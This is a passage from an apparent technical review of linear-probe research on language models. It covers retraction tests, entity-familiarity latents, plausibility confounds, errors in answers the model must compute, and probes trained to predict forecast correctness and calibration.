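A retraction can happen without any change in belief. Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries and the baseline probe uses only the first, with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. A true statement with the activation (1, −3) scores 1, so the probe accepts it. The experimenters then relabel a group that has high values on the second entry. Retraining the probe to include that group changes *w* to (1, 0.5), and the same statement now scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The probe rejects it because its second entry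 is low, which has nothing to do with its truth.

Expansions can have an equally simple cause. If the relabelled group lies between the true and false statements, the boundary moves towards the false ones, and true statements that were just outside it then fall inside it.

There is a fair argument for treating retractions as a measure of separability, since the arrangement of activations is a fact about the model. If a model kept truth well apart from everything else, a probe could take in a relabelled group without losing any true statements. But retractions don't show whether the model's beliefs are stable. Stable beliefs survive new evidence or a new context, and retraining a probe doesn't expose the model to either.

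The relabelled claims do not describe a coherent alternative world either. Each group contains both affirmative and negated statements, so when all the statements about fictional cities are relabelled as true, the labels imply both that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean and that it is not.

The retraction rate also leaves out false statements. A probe that accepted every sentence would have a retraction rate of zero and an expansion rate of 100%, which would look like perfect stability with added knowledge.

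The results also depend on the type of probe. Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with the mean-difference probe of Marks and Tegmark. In the sixteen-model version, relabelling fictional statements caused by far the most retractions, the opposite of the result with sAwMIL. In the current version, noise causes the most, with retraction rates of 40% for cities, 54% for medicine and 79% for words. They attribute this to the probe's dependence on group averages and call it "probe sensitivity". They are probably right, but sAwMIL's retractions also depend on both the probe and the model.

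The retracted statements fit a geometric explanation. Dies and colleagues grouped them by their activations and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, suggest what each group had in common. The shared features included rare or archaic words such as "rooftree" in 19 models, technical terms in 18, and nearly correct treatments in 12. Statements like these may have been close to the boundary from the start, so even a small movement would change their classification.

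### Prompting the models instead

The prompting experiments come closer to testing belief because they change what the model reads. Dies and colleagues ask the model whether a true statement is true, false or neither, both with and without 100 statements from one group placed before it. They then compare the two answers, counting both "false" and "neither" as not true.

The effects are much larger than with the probes. Across the 21 models, retraction rates often exceed 50%, and synthetic statements generally cause the most retractions. The sixteen-model version gives counts from which pooled rates can be calculated:

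| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 59% | 66% | 53% |
| All fictional | 43% | 60% | 45% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 40% | 62% | 46% |

The order of the groups stayed largely the same when Dies and colleagues used 20 or 50 statements, and when the comparison prompt also began with a list of true statements. Prompt length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between synthetic and fictional statements.

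But it is unclear whether the models gave up any beliefs. A hundred sentences about places like Norminsk make the conversation look like it is about made-up geography, so "neither" becomes a more reasonable answer about an unfamiliar real city. The models also answered poorly before reading any extra text. In the sixteen-model version, they accepted only 61% of true statements about cities, 41% of those about medicine and 40% of those about word definitions.

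The results were also similar whether the fictional statements were all true in their stories or included false ones. The models may have responded more to the kind of text than to its claims.

### Truth inside a story

The label "neither" is disputable for claims that are correct within their fiction. A reader told that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean will probably agree, taking the sentence to be about the cartoon. Ying and colleagues interpreted the sentence about Frodo in the same way.

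Dies and colleagues chose "neither" because they wanted to measure truth in the real world. The choice makes most sense in medicine, where a probe should not score a comic-book cure as true. For other statements, "false" is just as defensible, as it was for Ombrelitz. For example, their dataset places Quahog, the setting of the cartoon *Family Guy*, in Rhode Island, and the real Rhode Island has no such town. Definitions are even harder to label, because Dahl's readers know what a snozzberry is, and it is unclear what else a definition needs to be true.

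To allow for this, the study has a condition that relabels only the fictional statements that are true in their stories. The claims that are false in their stories keep the label "not true", so this condition avoids the contradictions described earlier. With sAwMIL it makes little difference to the number of retractions. With the mean-difference probe in the current version, it has a large effect:

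| Relabelled group, mean-difference probe | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fictional | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

This may be because the probe finds its direction by subtracting the "false" average from the "true" average. Relabelling all the fictional statements as true puts everything distinctive about fiction into the "true" average, which tilts the direction towards fiction. When only the statements that are true in the story are relabelled, fiction is in both averages and partly cancels out, leaving the difference between being right and being wrong about the story.

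The low retraction rates suggest that this difference is compatible with the direction for ordinary truth, as expected from Ying and colleagues' results. But the condition also changes fewer labels, which would reduce retractions anyway. If the two directions agree, a probe trained on real cities might give the claim about Bikini Bottom a high score, which would be wrong under Dies and colleagues' labels but correct under Ying and colleagues'.

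### Signals for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked directly for signals of whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction is called a latent, and most latents are zero for any given token.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. They then looked at the last token of each name and calculated how often each latent was active:

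separation score = share of unknown entities with the latent active − share of known entities with it active

A latent active for 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. To find a general signal, Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. They found a latent for known entities in the same way. The best latents were in the middle layers. The "unknown" latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

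Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The "unknown" latents were active more often on these titles and the "known" latents less often. Some of the titles may still have been in the training data. Because the songs are real, claims about who recorded them are true or false, so the signal seems to reflect what the model recognises, whether or not a claim has a truth value.

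A three-way probe trained on synthetic names could easily learn to output "neither" when the model can't recall facts about a name. The fictional Bikini Bottom should then count as known, since the model can recall facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues also argued that these latents affect behaviour. When they added the "unknown" direction to Gemma 2 2B's activations, the model declined to answer almost every question about unknown entities, and even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

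Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that the latents separate the two groups. On 800 held-out entities, the AUROC was 0.874 for the "known" latent and 0.745 for the "unknown" one. They also reproduced the steering effect. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the latent far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the latent to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

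The test with aliases is the most relevant to strange names. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". The common names also raised the "known" latent. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of the gain in accuracy, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. The latent therefore responds to how recognisable the name is, while the model's ability to answer depends on other parts of the activation.

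Detecting an invented entity and acting on the detection may also be separate processes. Galeone and colleagues (2026), cited by Che and Li, found that the direction for detecting fabricated entities can differ from the one that makes a model refuse. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tests a Polish adaptation of this approach with invented names that do not match real people. It reports that steering can suppress a model's abstentions as easily as cause them, and warns that a system that abstains on every unfamiliar name will abstain more often on real but little-known entities.

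## Factual questions the model cannot answer

Some claims are true or false, but the model cannot tell which, either because it never learned the relevant fact, such as the population of Tiztoutine, or because it did not finish the calculation. If the activations carry no information about whether such a claim is true, the probe's score must depend on something else, perhaps how plausible the claim looks.

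### How a probe could fall back on plausibility

Suppose a probe's score has two parts:

*s* = 4 × truth signal + 0.5 × plausibility

Let the truth signal be +1 if the activations mark a claim as true, −1 if they mark it as false, and 0 if they carry no information either way. Let plausibility be +1 for a natural-looking claim and −1 for an odd one. The logistic function then gives these values:

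| Claim | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Known to be false | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Unknown to the model | 0.62 | 0.38 |

For known facts, plausibility changes the probe's score by less than 0.02, and every true claim scores higher than every false one. An experimenter who tested the probe only on known facts would measure an AUROC of 1 and would probably not notice the effect of plausibility. For unknown facts, plausibility alone determines how the claims rank, and it separates their scores by 0.24.

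Ranking unknown claims by plausibility can look like knowledge of which ones are true. Suppose 70% of the true unknown claims are plausible, but only 30% of the false ones. If we draw one true and one false claim at random, the true one is more plausible in 49% of pairs, the false one in 9%, and they tie in 42%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.70, even though the truth signal is zero for every claim. If the false claims were as plausible as the true ones, the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

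The unknown claims get middling values here only because of the scale of the scores. If both coefficients were four times as large, the values would be 0.88 and 0.12.

The truth signal can also be weak rather than absent. With a signal of strength *t*, an implausible truth scores 4*t* − 0.5 and a plausible falsehood scores 0.5 − 4*t*. As *t* falls, plausibility gradually affects the scores more relative to truth, and below *t* = 0.125 the falsehood scores higher.

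### Plausible falsehoods about known facts

Marks and Tegmark showed that truth probes don't detect only plausibility. Their probes worked on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less probable text than false ones (after "The city of Paris is not in", a model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country). Control probes trained on their "likely" dataset of non-factual text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements. So the first coefficient in the formula can't be zero. But Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models were very likely to know, so the truth signal was nearly always present, and their control doesn't show what a probe does without it.

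Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, made the false statements harder to spot. Azaria and Mitchell's random substitutions had produced absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." Servedio and colleagues instead listed every alternative ending for each true statement and used the model to compute the perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is) of each version. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. Then they sampled a false version whose perplexity was less than 10% higher than the true version's.

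They tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier, trained on the original statements, with activations from layer 16 of Llama 2-7b:

| Topic | Accuracy, random falsehoods | Accuracy, plausible falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% |
| Average | 83% | 74% |

The selection favoured facts that the model probably knew, which alone should have made the new test easier, yet accuracy fell by nine points on average. Part of the original accuracy therefore seems to have come from the false statements being implausible. The effect varies a lot by topic, although the figure for animals comes from only 116 sentences. Most of the signal remained, since accuracy still averaged 74% on falsehoods that look as natural as the truth.

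Another of their experiments comes closer to testing facts that the model doesn't securely know. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the answers. Classifiers trained and tested on these answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the model and layer. This is what the fallback would lead us to expect, since the model produced both the true and the false answers and presumably treated both as plausible. Servedio and colleagues suspect that variety in the answers also contributed, because trivia answers differ much more in subject and wording than sentences built from templates.

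Hiding the evidence is another way to measure how much plausibility contributes to a probe's performance. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, a list of premises and a possible conclusion. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.962. When they removed the premises, leaving no way to tell whether the conclusion followed, a probe still reached 0.817.

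The result depended heavily on how the invalid conclusions were made. When they negated the valid conclusion, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.933 without any premises. When they kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, it reached only 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. A probe's AUROC on claims that the model cannot settle may therefore depend more on how the experimenter wrote the false claims than on the model.

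### Unfamiliar wording weakens the signal

The truth signal may fade even when the model knows the fact. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements to look less like a model's training text. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and put them in the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. They then plotted the probes' AUROC against the average perplexity of each altered dataset.

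On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 0.96 or higher and got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened with three other datasets and with ten models from four families, though at very different rates. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a fitted line. With a non-linear probe, the slope was an almost flat −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested.

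Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so the probes had seen typos in training. The decline therefore suggests that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations themselves. Missing knowledge does not explain the decline, because it also occurred when they kept only the exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. On those questions, the AUROC was higher throughout but fell slightly faster, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set.

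In the formula above, this corresponds to a smaller truth signal for oddly worded claims, so plausibility would determine more of the ranking. It doesn't mean that the probe scores odd claims as false. Perplexity also doesn't fully predict the decline. Translation reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, and negation changed neither. The AUROC fell less for some subjects with high perplexity, such as electrical engineering, than for familiar ones such as American history.

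### Recalling something is different from recalling the truth

So far, the truth signal for an unknown fact has been zero or weak, but it could also be strong and wrong. Barack Obama lived in Chicago for many years, and the two names often appear together, so a model asked for Obama's birthplace may answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". For an obscure person like Brenda Johnston, the model has no relevant information and may answer "Portland" just because it is a city.

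In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated these two types of error. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata facts and recorded the completions. For each wrong answer, they repeated the run while blocking later tokens from attending to the subject's name. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it depended on what the model had stored about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

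They then trained probes to tell correct answers from one type of error at a time, using the activation at the last token before the answer. For comparison, they also tried to detect errors from the probability of the answer and from the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The AUROCs were:

| Predictor | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
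|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Unassociated errors are easy to detect, and page views alone predict them nearly as well as the probe does. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the model has much information about the subject, without detecting whether the answer is right.

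Associated errors look much more like correct recall than unassociated errors do. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the activations for unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another (identical directions would give 1). The average had dropped to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because each activation now carried information about its own subject. In a two-dimensional plot, associated errors largely overlapped with correct answers, while unassociated errors formed a separate group.

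Training the model to decline questions gave a similar split. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. But it refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. A slightly weaker conclusion seems justified, because an AUROC of 0.69 is poor but well above chance, so some information about correctness remains. Part of the result is also unsurprising, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject's name at least as much as an average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also show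 that disturbing the activations at the subject and at the last token affects associated errors and correct answers alike.

Another difference from truth probing is that Cheang and colleagues read activations while the model was producing its own answer, whereas a truth probe is applied to a finished statement that somebody else wrote. The model may process "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" differently when it is given the whole sentence than when it generates the sentence itself.

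If the result does carry over, the formula needs two changes. A false claim based on a strong association would have a truth signal close to +1, so the probe would give it about 0.99 rather than 0.62. Claims about obscure subjects might also have a nonzero signal. If the truth direction partly measures recall, a failure to recall would push a claim towards "false" whether it is true or not. Researchers could test this by adding "not" to claims about facts the model demonstrably does not know. A probe that relies on recall should score both versions low.

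### Answers that the model has to compute

Some claims require the model only to calculate with facts it already knows. Poulis and colleagues wrote a series of increasingly complex claims about the same set of well-known cities. The simplest are single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and". The more complex ones state how many cities on a list of two, five or six are in a given country. A parallel series uses arithmetic with one, two or three operations, where the wrong results are at most 10 away from the right one.

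A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was trained and tested on the same kind of statement was almost perfect when the statements listed two cities, but its AUROC fell to about 0.75 with five. Almost all of the drop came between two cities and three. Poulis and colleagues suspect that counting causes the difficulty, because with two cities the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct did not help, and made the probes worse on the longer lists.

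Testing a probe on harder claims than it was trained on reduced its performance further. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 0.6 on five-city lists, and one trained on arithmetic with two operations reached about 0.65 with three. Part of this loss must come from the probe, since a probe trained directly on five-city lists reached 0.75 using the same activations. It also isn't certain that the model failed to work out the answers, because Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own performance, leaving that to future work. The model could in principle reach the answer and represent it in a form that a linear probe misses.

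Villuri and colleagues designed a task that also controls for plausibility. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model is then given a claimed final position and has to classify it as correct or incorrect. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so true and false positions have exactly the same distribution. A probe given only the claimed position had an AUROC of 0.500, the level expected from chance.

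They also measured the model's own leaning, by subtracting its internal score for the answer "NO" from its score for "YES". The results for Qwen3-0.6B were:

| Length of path | Claimed position alone | YES–NO difference | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 steps | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 steps | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The model answered "YES" every time, on both short and long paths. On short paths, the probe still found some information about the correct answer, more than the model's own leaning toward "YES" or "NO" contained. On long paths it found almost none, even with 1,600 examples. The limit of about three steps applies to this tiny model, and a larger one could track the ant for longer.

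This is the closest available case to the bottom row of the first table with plausibility also removed. Both terms in the formula are then close to zero, so every claim should score about 0.5. An AUROC near 0.5 can't confirm this, because a probe that scores claims confidently but is right only half the time would also have an AUROC near 0.5.

### Predicting success before answering

Other researchers probe for whether the model can answer a question, rather than whether a claim is true. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activation at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. They let the model answer and noted whether it was right. They call the difference between the mean activations for correctly and wrongly answered questions the in-advance correctness direction.

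They found this direction using trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs compare as follows with a predictor that sees only the text of the question and with the confidence that the model states when asked:

| Questions | Correctness direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
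| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The direction transfers well between factual subjects but is no better than chance on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the activation before the answer begins, so it can't reflect any calculation the model does while writing. The direction appears to track what the model can recall.

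Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt told them to give an answer in a set format. These questions had the lowest scores, below those that the model attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could also be read as a measure of confidence. The extreme cases among the birth-year questions fit this reading. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors dated A. A. Milne's birth to 1892, ten years too late. This error about a famous author resembles what Cheang and colleagues call associated errors, though nobody tested whether it meets their definition.

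This direction gives each question a single score, before there is any answer to evaluate, so it can't distinguish true claims from false ones, as a truth probe is meant to. For example, "How many people live in Tiztoutine?" might get a low score. That score would apply equally to the claim that the town has more than 5,000 inhabitants and the claim that it doesn't, although only one of them is true.

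Truth scores and correctness scores also differ on known facts. A model that has learned where Riga is will probably answer a question about its location correctly, so the question gets a high correctness score. The claim that Riga is in Portugal should still get a low score from a truth probe, because it contradicts what the model has learned. A low truth score can therefore mean that the model has good evidence against a claim, while a low correctness score means that it probably has no reliable answer.

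A probe that reads the question together with a proposed answer is closer to judging a claim. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 multiple-choice questions to look for a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. When they subtracted the activation for a question with no answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer, the resulting direction was very consistent across questions but nearly useless for choosing answers. With Gemma-2-2B, it picked the right option 27.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for choosing the most probable text. They concluded that it reflected the presence of an answer rather than its correctness. Subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 66.5%.

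On individual pairs of questions and answers, their improved direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for text probability, so it contains some information beyond text probability, but not much. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for science questions, school subjects and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles. A probe trained on one type of question may therefore receive little truth signal from another type even where the model knows the answer, and the formula would not distinguish this from ignorance.

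### How much text and other models can predict

A probe on a model's activations may succeed without detecting anything specific to that model, because difficult questions are often difficult for everyone and their wording can reveal that they are difficult. In the trivia tests of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a predictor given only the question text beat the correctness direction for five of the six models, by about 0.05 for each. Its advantage disappeared on most other subjects, which suggests it had learned patterns specific to trivia.

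Visible features of an answer can be even more informative. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments and used two stronger models to grade them. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while the probe on its activations reached 0.818. The text features did so well because the models often failed visibly, by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions. This baseline matters less for truth probes trained on templates, where true and false statements have the same form.

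When Villuri and colleagues controlled the format and had Qwen3-0.6B judge finished conclusions, the activations did contain more information than the text. The probe reached 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of shared words between premises and conclusion. But the difference between the model's internal scores for "YES" and "NO" provided most of that advantage without a probe, reaching 0.887. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this difference reached 0.980, almost equal to the probe's 0.989.

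In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's activations do. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, one using its own activations and the others using activations from the other models.

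On the full sets of factual questions, the peers' activations predicted a model's success about as well as its own activations did for two of the three models. On mathematics, they did as well for all three. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that predicts Gemma's success will usually predict Llama's too. The peers' activations could therefore do well on these questions even if the probes were reading a model's private sense of whether it knew the answer.

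To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues evaluated the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage on factual questions. When the analysis also included the larger Qwen-3-32B as a competitor, the average advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model's own stored facts. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage at any depth.

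The advantage is real but small, and it comes from a difficult test. For Gemma on trivia, the published figures imply that the probe on its own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.53 where the models disagreed. The test also puts the peer models at a disadvantage, since any signal about their own success predicts the opposite result for the other model on these questions. This disadvantage can't fully explain the gap, because it also applied in mathematics, where there was no gap.

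Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns. On factual questions, the probe kept a substantial part of its predictive performance. A list of names and nouns can't be true or false, so much of what the probe used had to do with how familiar the subject was.

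## Statements about future events

Nobody knows yet whether "It will snow in Riga on 1 January 2030" is true. "Donald Trump will win the 2024 US presidential election" was settled in November 2024, but a model whose training data ends in 2023 has no record of the result. Unless the prompt includes the election result, such a model can only forecast whether either statement is true.

A good score for a statement about the future is a calibrated forecast, whether or not the outcome is known yet. A score of 0.7 for snow isn't wrong just because the day turns out dry. Experimenters can use outcomes as labels once the events have resolved, but until then they can check only whether the scores are consistent with each other. The scores for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and "People will land on Mars before 2040" should score at least as high as "People will land on Mars before 2035".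 Consistency is a weak test, because a probe that gave every claim 0.5 would pass both checks.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The usual measure for resolved events is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Suppose seven out of ten claims come true:

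| Score for the seven that came true | Score for the three that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Giving every claim 0.95 produces a worse Brier score than giving every claim 0.5, even though most of the claims came true. AUROC would not show this difference, because it is 0.5 for any constant score. Some papers reverse the sign of the Brier score so that higher is better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, a constant forecast of 50% on yes-or-no questions scores −0.25.

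A standard formula splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. Reliability is the squared gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies. For the constant 0.95, it is (0.95 − 0.7)², or about 0.06. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that came true from those that did not. It is 0 for any constant forecast and 0.21 in the bottom row. An experimenter can often fix a truth probe's poor reliability by rescaling its scores, but rescaling cannot add resolution.

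A Brier score also needs a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news articles or web search. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, which is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, at 0.234. A probe on a small model may therefore have very little forecasting information to find. The results don't show how well AI can forecast today, because these are older models working from memory.

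Keeping the outcomes out of the model is difficult. Li and colleagues count the same questions as "post-cutoff" for all four Claude models, but they list Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, so its training data may contain some of the answers. *Hindcast* (2026) sets a separate date for each market, the day before it closes, and instructs the model to use only information available by then. But Li and colleagues cite evidence that telling a model to forget does not reproduce real ignorance. This would be a particular problem for a probe, since a stored outcome could still affect the activations even when the model's answer follows the instruction.

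### The missing test

No published study appears to have applied a truth probe trained on settled facts to events that were unresolved at the model's knowledge cutoff. So nobody knows whether such a probe's score for "It will snow in Riga on 1 January 2030" would be a sensible forecast, a confident "true" or "false", or an arbitrary number.

Testing whether a probe's scores predict future events would not be difficult. An experimenter would train the probe on ordinary statements about topics such as cities and animals, then collect a few thousand questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff and rewrite each as a statement and its negation. The experimenter would then measure how well the probe's scores match the outcomes, and compare the results with three alternatives: the overall frequency of "yes", the model's own stated probability, and a classifier that uses only the text.

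Two versions of the Brier score would be useful. The raw version would measure how well the probe forecasts without adjustment. For the second, the experimenter would refit the offset and scale of the probe's scores on half of the questions and test on the rest, because the word "will" might shift every score by a similar amount. If the probe ranked outcomes as well as the model's own forecasts did, the result would support reading the probe's scores as credences. If the probe's AUROC were 0.5 while the model's forecasts did better, the forecasting information would have to lie outside the truth direction.

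Evidence from other kinds of transfer doesn't settle which result to expect. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. But when Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of lying, which they call expectation-inverted, it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually scored the false ones higher.

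The closest case involving time is in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which applies a truth probe trained on settled facts to false claims that people in earlier eras believed. The direction of a second probe, trained to distinguish what people in an era believed from what they considered false, was nearly at right angles to that of the truth probe. What people could reasonably have believed at a given date may therefore have its own direction, and a forecast is a belief of this sort. The paper warns that the truth probe may detect some property other than truth in these plausible-sounding falsehoods, and the same would apply to plausible predictions.

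### Probes trained on forecasts

Other researchers have trained new probes on forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. They also used two unmodified general models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

The questions came from OpenForesight, a collection that Chandak, Goel and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. One question is which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. The prompt includes some background, the rules for settling the question and, usually, five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is correct. Another language model then compares the answer with what happened.

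The probes learn to predict whether the answer will turn out correct. Unlike a probe that reads one full stop, they combine activations from many tokens, and Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- A mean-pooling probe uses the plain average of the activations.
- An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve the most weight.
- A covariance probe uses the way pairs of features rise and fall together across the text.

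Sarfati and colleagues tried each type of probe at all 36 layers of the 8B forecaster. Attention probes ranked the answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated, so they chose a covariance probe at layer 21.

Calibration was measured by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and finding the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, so 0 means perfect calibration.

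| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

For the 8B forecaster, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers no better than the model's stated confidence did, but the probe's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The GLM probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, although part of that advantage came from reasoning that already contained a draft answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the AUROC advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller advantage was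 not statistically significant.

The calibration comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the probes were fitted to thousands of past outcomes and the stated confidences were not. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of a model trained to report it, and its calibration error was then slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). The forecasting probe's calibration error rose to 0.140 on questions from a different news source, Al Jazeera, though the error for stated confidence was still higher at 0.178.

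Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The forecaster has not yet answered at that point, so the probes must be detecting something about the question. They may partly be detecting whether the news articles contain the answer, since the forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions where they did and on only 26% to 33% of the others. This can explain only part of the result, because the published figures suggest that the articles contained the answer for roughly a tenth of the questions, and detecting those questions would then give an AUROC of only about 0.62.

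The probe's output also changes with the evidence, as a credence should. Sarfati and colleagues removed an article or inserted a misleading one in 1,792 cases. In 84% of these cases, an attention probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability.

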